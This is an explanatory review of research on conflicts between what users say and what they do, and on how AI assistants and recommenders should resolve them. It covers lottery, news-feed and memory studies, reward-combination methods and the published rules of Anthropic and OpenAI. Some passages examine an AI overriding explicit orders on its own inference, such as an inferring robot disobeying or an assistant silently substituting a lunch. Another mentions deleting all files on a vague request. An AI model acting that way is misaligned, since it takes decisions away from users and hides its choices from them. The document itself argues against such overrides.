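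The overall gap of 3 points comes entirely from the 25% of problems on which the two agents disagreed. Each problem had two options, so exactly one agent was right in every disagreement. A 3-point gap therefore means that the choices were the better guide in about 56% of disagreements and the instructions in 44%. So even on a measure that favours behaviour, choices were only slightly more reliable than words when the two conflicted. When the agents agreed, they were right about 80% of the time.

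### Whether people or models know which to follow

An assistant could ask people which source to use. Ellis and Huang had every participant choose whether an agent should act on their past choices or their instructions. Most people picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but they predicted poorly. Excluding ties, 56% picked the agent that served them better, which isn't significantly different from guessing (p = 0.133).

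This result is less damning than it sounds, because the two agents disagreed on only about three of the 13 problems per person. With so few disagreements, luck strongly affected which agent did better. That also makes it hard to know how many people really communicate better through choices than through instructions, or the reverse. The choices did better for 46% of people and the instructions for 28%, but some of that variation would appear even if everyone were alike.

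Ellis and Huang also tested agents that had both people's written instructions and their choices. When the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude Opus 4.5 followed the instructions in 67% of cases and GPT-5.4 did so in 49%. If Claude's decisions about which source to follow were unrelated to which one was right, it would have been right in about 48% of these cases, compared with 56% if it had always followed the choices. That difference would lower its accuracy over all the problems by two percentage points.

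Ellis and Huang link the difference between the models to their training. They argue that Anthropic's method, which trains a model on written principles, explicitly prioritizes the goals a user states, while OpenAI's method of learning from human ratings doesn't do so in the same way. This is a conjecture, because the experiment compared two finished models that differ in many other respects, and the papers cited for the training methods date from 2022. To test it, researchers would need to train otherwise similar models by each method.

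Lotteries also favor past choices as a guide, because the new problems closely resembled the old ones. An instruction such as "avoid big risks" might be more useful for an unfamiliar decision. The lotteries involved neither immediate temptation nor pressure to impress friends. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that present bias or a wish to look good would make it unclear which choices to treat as a person's true preferences.

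### Recommending by actual or ideal preferences

Choosing what to read online involves more temptation than choosing between lotteries. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) built two recommenders for news articles. They first asked 898 people to rate how much they *actually* wanted to read each of 52 articles and how much they would *ideally* want to. They then trained models to predict both ratings from whether a person felt inclined to read other articles now or save them for later.

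In the main study, 6,488 new people reacted to 42 articles and then received a recommendation for one of ten others. The recommendation was the article they would actually most want to read, the one they would ideally most want to read, or a random one. Participants could choose the recommended article or let the researchers pick one at random, but everyone then had to read the recommended one, so the researchers could also collect reactions from people who would have skipped it.

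The table covers the 2,504 people for whom the two recommenders would have picked different articles. All the scores are on a seven-point scale.

| Measure | Article matched to actual preference | Article matched to ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the recommendation | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
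| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

A company would keep the recommender based on actual preferences if it measured only choices or enjoyment, but would replace it if it asked people whether they felt better off. The study used both kinds of measure with the same people and articles, so differences in participants or content can't explain the opposite results.

However, the experiment didn't test words against behaviour. People also had to say what they actually wanted, so both recommenders learned from self-reports. The experiment is better evidence that one person can truthfully give two answers to "What do you want?" An assistant that asks this has to make clear which answer it is asking for.

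Whether readers felt better off is also self-reported, and they were asked immediately after a single article. They may have rated personal finance tips as more worthwhile than a paternity scandal because that is the respectable answer. The study can't show whether anyone's finances improved.

### What feeds promote and what users say they want

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied a system that learned from behaviour. In February 2023, Twitter ranked posts by predicting whether a user would reply, repost, linger and so on. Milli and colleagues collected the first ten posts this ranking would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. They judged the ranking by asking users, for each post, whether they wanted to see others like it.

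Overall, users rated the posts chosen by the engagement ranking slightly higher than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political posts lower, by 0.18 standard deviations. Those political posts were also much angrier. Twitter had found in its own experiments that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement ranking. The ranking is therefore an improvement when measured by time spent, but by what users say they want, it makes almost no difference overall and makes political content worse.

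Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on users' words by reranking each person's roughly 20 posts according to their answers. The feed was less angry and less partisan, mostly because it dropped posts from the other political side, including those hostile to the user's own side. But posts that attacked the other side remained about as common. People may sincerely want a feed that flatters their side, so following their words doesn't remove every bias in their behaviour. Nobody used the simulated feed, and a much larger pool of posts might have included more civil ones from the other side.

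The kind of behaviour matters too. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) what values they held, and compared their answers with the values expressed in posts. Posts from accounts the users followed tended to express the values they had named, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the correlation was −0.15 for the values that the feed promoted from among those posts.

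Likes and reposts matched people's stated values fairly well. Replies matched them much less, and among Democrats the correlation was slightly negative (−0.07). People often reply to argue, so a reply can be a poor sign that they want more of the same. X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, and Epstein and colleagues suggest that this helps explain the gap between the feed and its users' values. They haven't tested that explanation directly, and their records of individual behaviour cover only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. If they are right, much of the apparent conflict between these users' words and actions comes from X's decision to treat argumentative replies as approval.

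In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults arranged news feeds by hand. These feeds resembled an engagement-maximising feed less than randomly generated feeds did. This shows that people's stated preferences differ from those revealed by their engagement, but it doesn't show which feed would serve them better.

*When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared the stated interests of 698 news readers with what they clicked. For 77% of readers, the category they clicked most was among their stated interests. But the average overlap between stated and clicked categories was only 0.23, where 0 means nothing in common and 1 means identical lists. Judged by clicks, the stated interests look incomplete, but clicks are also an incomplete record of interests because readers can only click on what the site shows them.

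### Feeds that users steer in plain language

Most platforms have learned little from users' words because users had few ways to say anything detailed. Language models let users describe a feed in ordinary sentences. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 400 people describe the feed they wanted on the social network Bluesky. Half then answered questions from an AI interviewer about the feed's purpose, its topics and the kinds of post that would improve or spoil it. The other half received similar guidance but revised their descriptions alone. A system then ranked real posts according to each description.

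Participants judged the feeds themselves. Of those who had the interview, 48% preferred the feed it produced to the one from their first description, 29% preferred the earlier feed and 23% were neutral. Among those who revised alone, preferences split almost evenly. The interview helped most when people had left their more specific or unusual tastes out of the first description. For example, a request for "funny posts" doesn't specify how much sarcasm the person will tolerate.

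This result qualifies the lottery experiment, because Ellis and Huang compared people's choices with instructions the people had written alone, which may understate what people can communicate when someone asks good questions. Repeating the lottery experiment with an interviewer would be useful, since Popowski and colleagues didn't compare their interviews with a feed based on past behaviour.

In *Compass*, Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested whether people's words can keep guiding a feed that also learns from what they watch. Their browser extension for YouTube Shorts lets users write what they want to see more of or avoid. It prompts them about uncertain cases while they scroll, and suggests new preferences when their reactions imply regret. It then adds and removes videos, and simulates viewing behaviour to shift YouTube's own recommendations towards what the user asked for.

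Fifteen people used either this system or a simpler version for ten days. With the simpler version, they had to remember to update their preferences and start the adjustment themselves. They almost never did, averaging 0.14 revisions each, compared with 11.5 for users of the full system. Content users wanted to see made up 49.3% of feeds and 58.7% of watch time with the full system, compared with 20.3% and 21.0% with the simpler one.

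The experiment had too few participants to establish the size of the effect, and it doesn't compare stated preferences with none, because both groups could state them. The watch times are still interesting because they measure behaviour. Users of the full system spent more time watching the content they had asked for than its share of the feed would predict. The viewing of the simpler version's users alone would have been a poor guide to how much of the content they had asked for they would watch if the feed offered more of it.

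### Language models with an instruction and contrary evidence

A user's instruction can also conflict with an earlier pattern in the same conversation. *Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) tested whether 13 language models followed the instruction or the pattern. In each test conversation, the user asked for a certain kind of answer to every question. The researchers then inserted between one and 50 exchanges in which the assistant had answered in a different way, and asked one more question. The table shows how often each model followed the instruction, averaged over the different numbers of exchanges. A fixed answer was a set word or sentence, while a task might be to translate the question into Russian when the assistant had translated the earlier ones into French.

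| Model | Fixed answer | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 62% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 26% | 32% |
| Kimi K2 | 13% | 54% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 11% | 22% |
| GPT-5.2 | 10% | 57% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 8% | 38% |
| Qwen3 30B | 4% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 19% |
| Hermes-4 70B | 2% | 4% |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 32% |

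Answers were scored on whether they followed the instruction, which seems fair because the user had said it applied to every question. But the contrary pattern came from the assistant's previous wrong answers, which the user had at most let pass without complaint, so these scores don't measure how a model would treat the user's own behaviour.

Letting models reason before answering raised GPT-5.2's score on the tasks from 57% to 92% and Hermes-4's from 4% to 60%. Results also depended on what the instruction said. Claude Opus 4.6 followed fixed-answer instructions 87% of the time when they suited its training, such as "I love being helpful", and 6% of the time when they went against it, such as "I hate being helpful". Users can't assume that a model will give every instruction the same weight or behave the same way under different settings.

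A single sentence can sometimes override an instruction. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to treat one word as if it meant another, across 870 ordered pairs of words. For example, if "letter" means "mouse", the model should complete "The cat chased the tiny gray…" with "letter". On average, the instruction raised the probability of the redefined word from 0% to 59%. But if an ordinary sentence about a mouse came between the instruction and the sentence to be completed, "mouse" again became the more probable completion. Without the instruction, such sentences had little effect.

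Strictly, the instruction was about how to understand a word, while the test measured which word the model would produce, so returning to "mouse" wasn't clearly disobedient. The test had no right answer to score against and showed only a change in probabilities. The result comes from one fairly small model, but it suggests that a model may treat an incidental sentence as a correction when the user didn't intend one.

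Assistants that remember their users can make a similar mistake with old preferences. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, give the example of a user who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for something to help them sleep. The stored preference is true but irrelevant. In their tests, models had to decide whether a stored preference should determine the answer, inform it or play no part. The tests scored models against human annotators' judgement of what each invented user meant.

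| | Ignored a preference that didn't apply | Recognised one that should determine the answer |
|---|---|---|
| People | 86% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 96% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 24% |

The models did this badly even though the researchers had told them to consider whether each preference applied. Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences, but four models are too few to establish a trend, and the smallest did worst.

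Their remedy applies Bayes' rule, as the joint models of words and actions do. The system estimates how the user would have phrased the request if they had wanted the stored preference to apply. For example, someone who wanted energetic music at bedtime would probably have said so. The method improved accuracy by about 35% and fixed nearly 80% of a set of bad responses from a large commercial assistant.

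Relying on the request alone would cause the opposite problem. *From Profiling to Synthesis* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who loves spicy food, has just had a wisdom tooth out and asks an assistant to order dinner. The request mentions neither fact, and the user's taste for spicy food is now a bad guide. The paper's 6,962 tasks hide such clues in long, simulated histories. GPT-5.1 scored 69.2 out of 100 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 66.9. DeepSeek-V3.2's score rose to 81.9 with a system that searched the history more thoroughly and worked out what it implied for the task. Language models did the scoring, based on preferences that the researchers had given each simulated user. DeepSeek-V3.2 was one of the judges, so its own scores deserve some caution.

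Another approach, in *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences* (2026), uses a simple statistical program to learn a user's habits and a language model to handle explicit requests. Programs that used only the habits did much worse on explicit requests than the combined system, which followed them almost perfectly. This works when the system can detect that a request is meant as an exception to the user's habits. The test doesn't cover a user who asks for one thing but would be happier with another.

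Newer models have replaced most of the ones tested in these experiments, so the scores are a poor guide to current products. The results still show that systems built for similar purposes can treat the same conflict very differently.

### Looking for a less partial yardstick

Researchers can describe a result in a way that assumes which measure of people's preferences is correct. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), people ranked urgency as the most important reason for wanting help, although it didn't predict their choices. Calling this a misprediction assumes that the choices were right. The earlier study of people's priorities for AI responses used ratings as the standard instead, but a mismatch there can also leave it unclear which measure is wrong.

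Testing each source against a measure of the other kind can reduce the problem. If recommendations based on people's words also do better on a later measure of behaviour, shared errors are a less likely explanation. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts, covering seven large platforms, which concluded that ranking partly by survey answers can make users more likely to keep using a platform. This supports relying on words more strongly than a satisfaction survey would, but continued use isn't a neutral measure either, since people may return out of habit, as in the model of users whose impulsive side keeps them viewing.

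Participants in the study by Khambatta and colleagues said they would pay about 19% more per month for recommendations based on their ideal preferences. But they paid nothing, and people often overstate what they would pay. A real subscription would be better evidence, especially if people renewed it after several months.

Outcomes can provide a measure that is separate from people's statements and choices. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) considers a user who is learning a subject but keeps asking for direct answers. The student might give higher ratings to an assistant that supplies the answers, but do better in an end-of-term exam with one that makes them work. The exam would measure how much they had learned, so it is the right measure only if their goal was to learn the subject, and the main evidence for that may be that they said so.

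## What an assistant should do while the conflict is unresolved

An assistant usually has to act before it can learn whether a person's words or actions were the better guide. For example, Alice asks for toast but eats cake, and she wants her lunch at noon whether or not the assistant has worked out why.

The assistant could multiply the likelihoods of Alice's words and actions and act on the result, but this can go badly wrong when its model of her is mistaken. Suppose it trusts both her words and her actions at 99 to 1, and Alice says "toast" and then eats one cake. Suppose also that there is a third possible goal, soup, and that all three goals are equally likely at the start. The assistant assumes that someone who wants soup would say "toast" 20% of the time and eat cake 20% of the time. The products are about 0.01 for toast, 0.01 for cake and 0.04 for soup, so the assistant gives soup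 a probability of 67%. Nothing Alice said or did points to soup, which comes out ahead only because the model's predictions about people who want soup are vaguer, so no evidence counts strongly against it.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that when sources conflict because a model is wrong, multiplying the likelihoods of the evidence from each source will probably produce useless results. Modelling people's biases would help, but the researchers doubt that anyone can model them exactly.

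### Keeping more goals open

One method starts with two reward functions, one inferred from each source. A reward function calculates an outcome's value by multiplying each of its features by a weight and adding the results.

In one example, an assistant has to book Alice a flight. She asks for the shortest one, but she has usually booked cheap ones. Her request translates into weights of −1 per dollar and −9 per hour, while her past bookings translate into weights of −9 per dollar and −1 per hour.

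| Flight | Value by her request | Value by her bookings | Best if an hour is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1, 9 hours | −82 | −18 | Less than $0.25 |
| $2, 5 hours | −47 | −23 | $0.25 to $1.33 |
| $6, 2 hours | −24 | −56 | $1.33 to $3 |
| $9, 1 hour | −18 | −82 | More than $3 |

By her request, an hour is worth $9 to Alice. By her bookings, it is worth about 11 cents. Krasheninnikov and colleagues set four requirements for the wider set of rewards that the assistant should consider:

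- **Mixed weights.** Each source may be right about some features and wrong about others, so the set should include every reward that takes each weight from one source or the other. Here that adds two rewards, both of which count a dollar and an hour equally and favour the $2 flight.
- **Trade-offs in between.** Alice may value an hour at $2, which makes the $6 flight best. No mixture of the original weights would select that flight, so the set should also cover intermediate values. The assistant should then check with Alice before booking.
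- **Respect for agreement.** If both sources lead to the same behaviour, most rewards in the set should lead to it too. A robot that has learned from both sources to wash dishes with soap shouldn't need to ask about soap.
- **Balance.** The behaviour favoured by each source should have about the same probability. Otherwise an assistant that is trying to keep both possibilities open may sacrifice one of them.

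Relying on what a speaker's words and actions agree about is in tension with dividing weight between the two. The more an assistant relies on that agreement, the less protection it has if both are misleading about the same thing.

Their algorithm, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), builds the set by simulation:

1. Pick a share at random, such as 30%.
2. Simulate a batch of behaviour in which about 30% of the examples come from someone pursuing the first reward and the rest from someone pursuing the second.
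3. Find the single reward that best explains the whole batch, using the β rule.
4. Repeat with new shares.

Each reward found this way leads, on average, to a blend of the behaviours that the two original rewards would produce. Acting on it therefore does no worse, on average, than acting on the worse of the two originals. MIRD also meets the requirements of agreement and balance.

MIRD fails the other two, as the flight example shows. A blend of the cheapest and the shortest flight always has dollars and hours that add up to 10. The middle flights add up to 7 and 8, so any real chance of booking them would bring the average below 10. MIRD therefore gives almost no probability to the flights that a person with moderate tastes would choose.

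A variant called MIRD-IF, for "independent features", simulates people pursuing every mixture of the original weights. This restores the middle flights and meets the requirements for mixed weights and intermediate trade-offs. But MIRD-IF preserves agreement only when all the mixtures lead to the same behaviour. The number of mixtures also doubles with each feature, so 20 features would produce about a million.

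### A robot with one jar of flour

Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested seven ways of combining rewards in a small simulated kitchen. A robot can turn flour into pasta, or into dough and then into cake or toast, and it can't undo any of these steps. It chooses actions by a rule that penalises closing off options:

score of an action = expected value − λ × expected loss of future value

The loss is how much less the robot could achieve after the action than after doing nothing, averaged over the rewards in the set. Because the penalty applies to single actions and not to whole plans, the robot can begin a plan and stop just before the step that would rule something out.

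In one test, the first source valued cake at 3, the second valued toast at 3, and both valued pasta at 1. With MIRD, the robot made dough, which kept cake and toast possible but gave up pasta. With MIRD-IF, it left the flour alone, because both high values might be mistakes, in which case pasta would be best. Krasheninnikov and colleagues count making dough as a success for agreement and a failure for mixed weights, so the test can't show which choice was right. The right choice depends on how badly wrong the sources are likely to be.

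When both sources favoured cake, the robot baked one under both MIRD and MIRD-IF. It didn't under a simpler method, which put a bell curve around the average of the two rewards, because the curve left about a 22% chance that cake was undesirable. In a test where one source valued toast much more than the other valued cake, the robot always made toast when the two rewards were added together. It was least likely to make toast under MIRD and MIRD-IF, though it sometimes did nothing under these methods.

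These results come from five runs per setting in a toy kitchen, and none of the runs tests whether the wider set helps an assistant ask better questions, as the flight example requires. MIRD also ignores how much evidence supports each reward, so nine cakes and one sentence count equally unless the designer changes their shares. Equal weighting is reasonable if the designer doesn't know which model is wrong, but it wastes information if later outcomes have shown that one source is more reliable.

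### When a question is worth its cost

The assistant could also just ask Alice. A simple rule compares the expected cost of a mistake with the cost of the question:

ask if P(wrong) × cost of an error > cost of the question

After Alice says "toast" and eats two cakes, the basic joint model gives cake a probability of 0.64, so an assistant that ordered cake would have a 36% chance of being wrong. If an error is 10 times as bad as asking a question, the expected loss from ordering without asking is 3.6 times the loss from asking, so the assistant should ask. At this ratio, it should ask whenever its chance of being wrong is above 10%.

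The chance of being wrong is still 12% after a third cake but only 3% after a fourth, when the assistant would stop asking. If the cakes all come from one habit, though, the probability of toast stays at 0.69 however many she eats, and asking remains worthwhile. An overconfident model can therefore lead the assistant to choose the wrong lunch and also keep it from asking the question that would have revealed the mistake, which is a good practical reason to consider more goals.

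The rule assumes that the answer will settle the matter, but the answer is another statement from Alice, and her statements already conflict with her actions. If her answer is as reliable as her first statement and independent of it, asking cuts the chance of error from 36% to 10% and reduces the expected loss by 2.6, which is still more than the loss from asking. If she says "toast" again for the same reason as before, asking doesn't reduce the expected loss at all. This makes "What would you like?" a poor question while the same friends are still at the table.

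It may help to show her the discrepancy by asking, "You asked for toast, but you've had cake the last two days. Shall I still order toast?" She might reply that she is trying to cut down, or that she only said it because of her friends. Either reply would explain the conflict, whereas just repeating her request for toast would not. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* recommends that an AI adviser raise possible biases gently, as something anyone in that position might face. That seems a sensible way to phrase such a question.

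Offering a concrete choice can be even more informative. If the assistant offers Alice the $2 flight and the $6 flight, her answer shows whether an hour is worth more than $1.33 to her. One more choice between two flights then identifies the best of the four. She doesn't have to say how much she values her time, which she may not know. To learn which lunch she would endorse on reflection, the assistant should offer her the lunch options the day before, away from the counter.

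An assistant doesn't need to ask about every uncertainty immediately. Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out that people would be unhappy with a household robot that had to learn how they wanted their walls painted before it would bake a cake. Until it needs to ask, the assistant can take steps that suit every likely answer, such as making dough or reserving a refundable seat.

### When an inferring robot beats an obedient one

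*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies what happens when a robot acts on its own inference instead of asking. In each round of the simulations, a person orders one of ten actions. Each action has ten features, and only the person knows how much weight each one carries. The person chooses orders by the β rule, so some orders are mistakes. One robot carries out every order. Another uses all the orders so far to estimate the person's weights, then takes the action that seems best.

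The inferring robot can do better than the obedient one because random mistakes cancel out over many orders. Once it has a good estimate of what the person wants, it can recognise when an order is a mistake. Milli and colleagues prove that, with a correct model, the best inferring robot never does worse on average than the obedient one, and does better overall unless the person never makes mistakes. Eventually it follows only the orders that are best. The more error-prone the person is, the more the robot gains in the end, but the longer it takes to learn.

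An assistant must sometimes disobey to do better than it would by just following orders, but this becomes dangerous when its model is missing something. Suppose an assistant judges lunches only by portion size and assumes that larger portions are either always better or always worse. If Alice orders the medium lunch because she likes the taste, no weight on size can make it the best choice. A positive weight favours the large lunch and a negative one favours the small, so the assistant will never bring her the medium, however often she orders it.

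In the simulations, robots that failed to track some relevant features disobeyed more than they should have and could do worse than the obedient robot. Robots that tracked extra, irrelevant features were more obedient than they needed to be but still did better than the obedient robot. A designer who isn't sure what people care about should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

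The method of estimation also matters. A robot that uses no prior and picks the weights that make the orders most probable will follow a first order if any weights could make that order best. A wrong β doesn't change this robot's actions, because it only scales all the weights up or down together. The theoretically best robot, which averages over all possible weights, has neither protection.

Milli and colleagues tested a robot that checks whether its model of what a person wants is missing a feature. It obeys for ten rounds and checks, for each order, whether it would have followed that order if it had seen no others. If it often wouldn't have, its model is probably missing a feature, so it keeps obeying. When features were missing, this robot did better than one that infers what the person wants without this check, and it did as well when they weren't.

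The results support inference only under generous assumptions, since the simulated people made random errors and the robot learned from their orders alone. A robot that also learned from Alice's lunches could mistake a persistent temptation for a preference, and the alarm isn't designed to detect that mistake. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that designers should err on the side of obedience for now.

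### Believing one thing and doing another

When people give an instruction, they show what they want, but they also exercise their right to decide. The inferring robot treats the order only as evidence of what they want, so it disobeys as soon as it expects a better result. If Alice asks for toast, an assistant may believe she would prefer cake and still owe her toast, just as a waiter brings what a regular customer orders even when he expects her to regret it.

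A designer could try to represent this right as an extra penalty. Suppose the penalty is 3 for bringing toast when Alice would prefer cake, and 30 for overruling a real wish for toast. The assistant should then override her request once the probability that she prefers cake exceeds 91%. In the basic model, three cakes bring that probability to 88% and a fourth brings it to 97%. The fourth cake would therefore let the assistant decide Alice's lunch for her, which seems wrong. It makes more sense to let the assistant's inference guide how it carries out a request and what it mentions beforehand, without giving the assistant authority to replace the request.

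The most direct reason for this separation is autonomy. Alice is entitled to decide what to have for lunch, even if she decides badly. The usual objections to paternalism are stronger when nobody has told her that someone else is deciding for her.

The consequences of an error also depend on who makes it. If Alice orders the wrong lunch, she knows what she asked for and can order differently tomorrow. If the assistant silently substitutes cake, she may think it misheard her, or she may eat the cake and say nothing, which would look like confirmation that the assistant chose correctly. One mistaken assumption can also affect every user of the same system at once. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* raises a related worry that if the company trained models to obey instructions according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be deciding moral questions on a very broad scale.

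Even when an assistant's inference is correct, privacy limits what it should do with it. To know about the cakes, the assistant has to keep records of Alice's behaviour, and acting on those records can reveal them to other people. The reminder "You usually have cake" is useful in a private message but embarrassing in front of the friends she wants to impress. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports an example from OpenAI's rules in which a user has told the model about her pregnancy, and the model must not reveal it when it later drafts an email to her colleagues.

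The last argument for following the user's request is the risk of manipulation. A company that earns more from cake than from toast can nearly always find some habit that seems to justify ordering cake. OpenAI has published a commitment to optimise responses for users' benefit and not for revenue, but outsiders can't easily check a company's motives. It is easier to check whether the assistant ordered what the user asked for. An assistant that acts on its predictions can also create the evidence for them, since every cake it orders adds to Alice's record of eating cake.

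The assistant still has to infer what Alice is asking for rather than take her request literally, as with the traveller who wanted a cheap flight but not a long layover. These arguments apply only once it has worked out what she is asking for and is inclined to do something else.

### High stakes and irreversible actions

Higher stakes mainly change when an assistant should pause. If an error is 1,000 times as bad as asking a question, the assistant should ask when its chance of being wrong is above one in a thousand. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gave the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". Few users would mean that, and the assistant can ask before it deletes anything. KIberblick reports a newer example of an agent that pays bills automatically but checks with the user if the payee's bank details have changed. The standing instruction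 covers the payment, but the change is a possible sign of fraud, and the user may not get the money back.

In both examples the assistant delays an action without substituting its own. A delay leaves the decision with the user, so it needs much less justification than a substitution. It can still do harm, for instance if the last seat on a flight sells while the assistant waits for an answer. When there is no time to ask, the assistant should choose between reasonable readings of the request by preferring the one that leads to the action that is easier to undo.

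Sometimes the person giving an instruction has no authority to give it. Milli and colleagues contrast a car owner who takes the wheel because the car is going too fast in snow with a child who accidentally switches on manual driving. The car should give way to the owner, even if it calculates that its speed is safe, but not to the child. Likewise, Alice's right to choose her lunch doesn't extend to choices that would seriously harm someone else.

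### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models to do

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules that bear on these conflicts. Anthropic published its current framework, *Claude's Constitution*, in January 2026 and treats it as the final authority on how Claude should behave. OpenAI released a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, organised around five values that include faithfulness to human intent and support for human agency.

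Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants its models to take requests literally. According to TechBriefly's *Anthropic revises Claude's constitution with 80 new pages of AI ethics* (2026), Claude should look for "the most plausible interpretation of what its principals want", meaning those whose instructions it acts on. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that more capable models must go beyond interpreting specific instructions while staying faithful to human intent.

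Under OpenAI's rules, as KIberblick reports them, preferences that a model infers from context may never override explicit instructions at the same or a higher level of authority. An assistant that had watched Alice eat nine cakes would therefore still order the toast she asked for. The model should also distinguish what a user said from what it concluded, and shouldn't turn a one-off request into a lasting preference unless the user asks it to. When something is unclear, sensitive or costly, it should state its assumption or ask.

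The Spec also covers cases where an instruction differs from what the person would endorse on reflection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the Spec's warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If a user may regret sending an angry email, the model can raise that possibility and help the user think it over, but it must not treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as a decision the user has already made.

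Anthropic addresses wellbeing more explicitly. TechBriefly quotes an instruction to consider "the long-term flourishing of the user and not just their immediate interests", and to balance such considerations appropriately. Under the constitution, Claude should also respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives. Mowshowitz describes the broader difference as OpenAI's rules of action versus Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. A ranking is easier to predict and check, but balancing considerations can account for details that the ranking's writer didn't foresee.

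Suppose Alice has told her assistant that she is giving up cake, and today she asks it to order cake. OpenAI's rule about inferred preferences doesn't settle this, because she stated both wishes. Its guidance on reflection would allow the assistant to remind her of the resolution, but not to order something else because it expects her to be glad later. Under Anthropic's approach, her long-term interests are a reason to mention the resolution, and her right to decide is a reason to order the cake if she still wants it. Assistants following the two approaches might well give the same reply, and would be more likely to differ over how strongly to press the point or whether to raise it again tomorrow.

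Mowshowitz criticises many of the Spec's new examples because several principles support the same answer, so the examples offer little guidance on hard cases. Alice's request for cake would be a more useful example, because following her present instruction conflicts with supporting her longer-term plan.

Published rules also describe intended behaviour, which can differ from what models do. OpenAI acknowledges that its deployed models don't yet fully reflect the Spec, and models in tests have varied widely in how they treat an instruction that conflicts with other evidence. KIberblick suggests asking a model why it personalised an answer, since the Spec requires an honest explanation. Alice could check more directly by repeating the request with the assistant's memory switched off and comparing the two orders.
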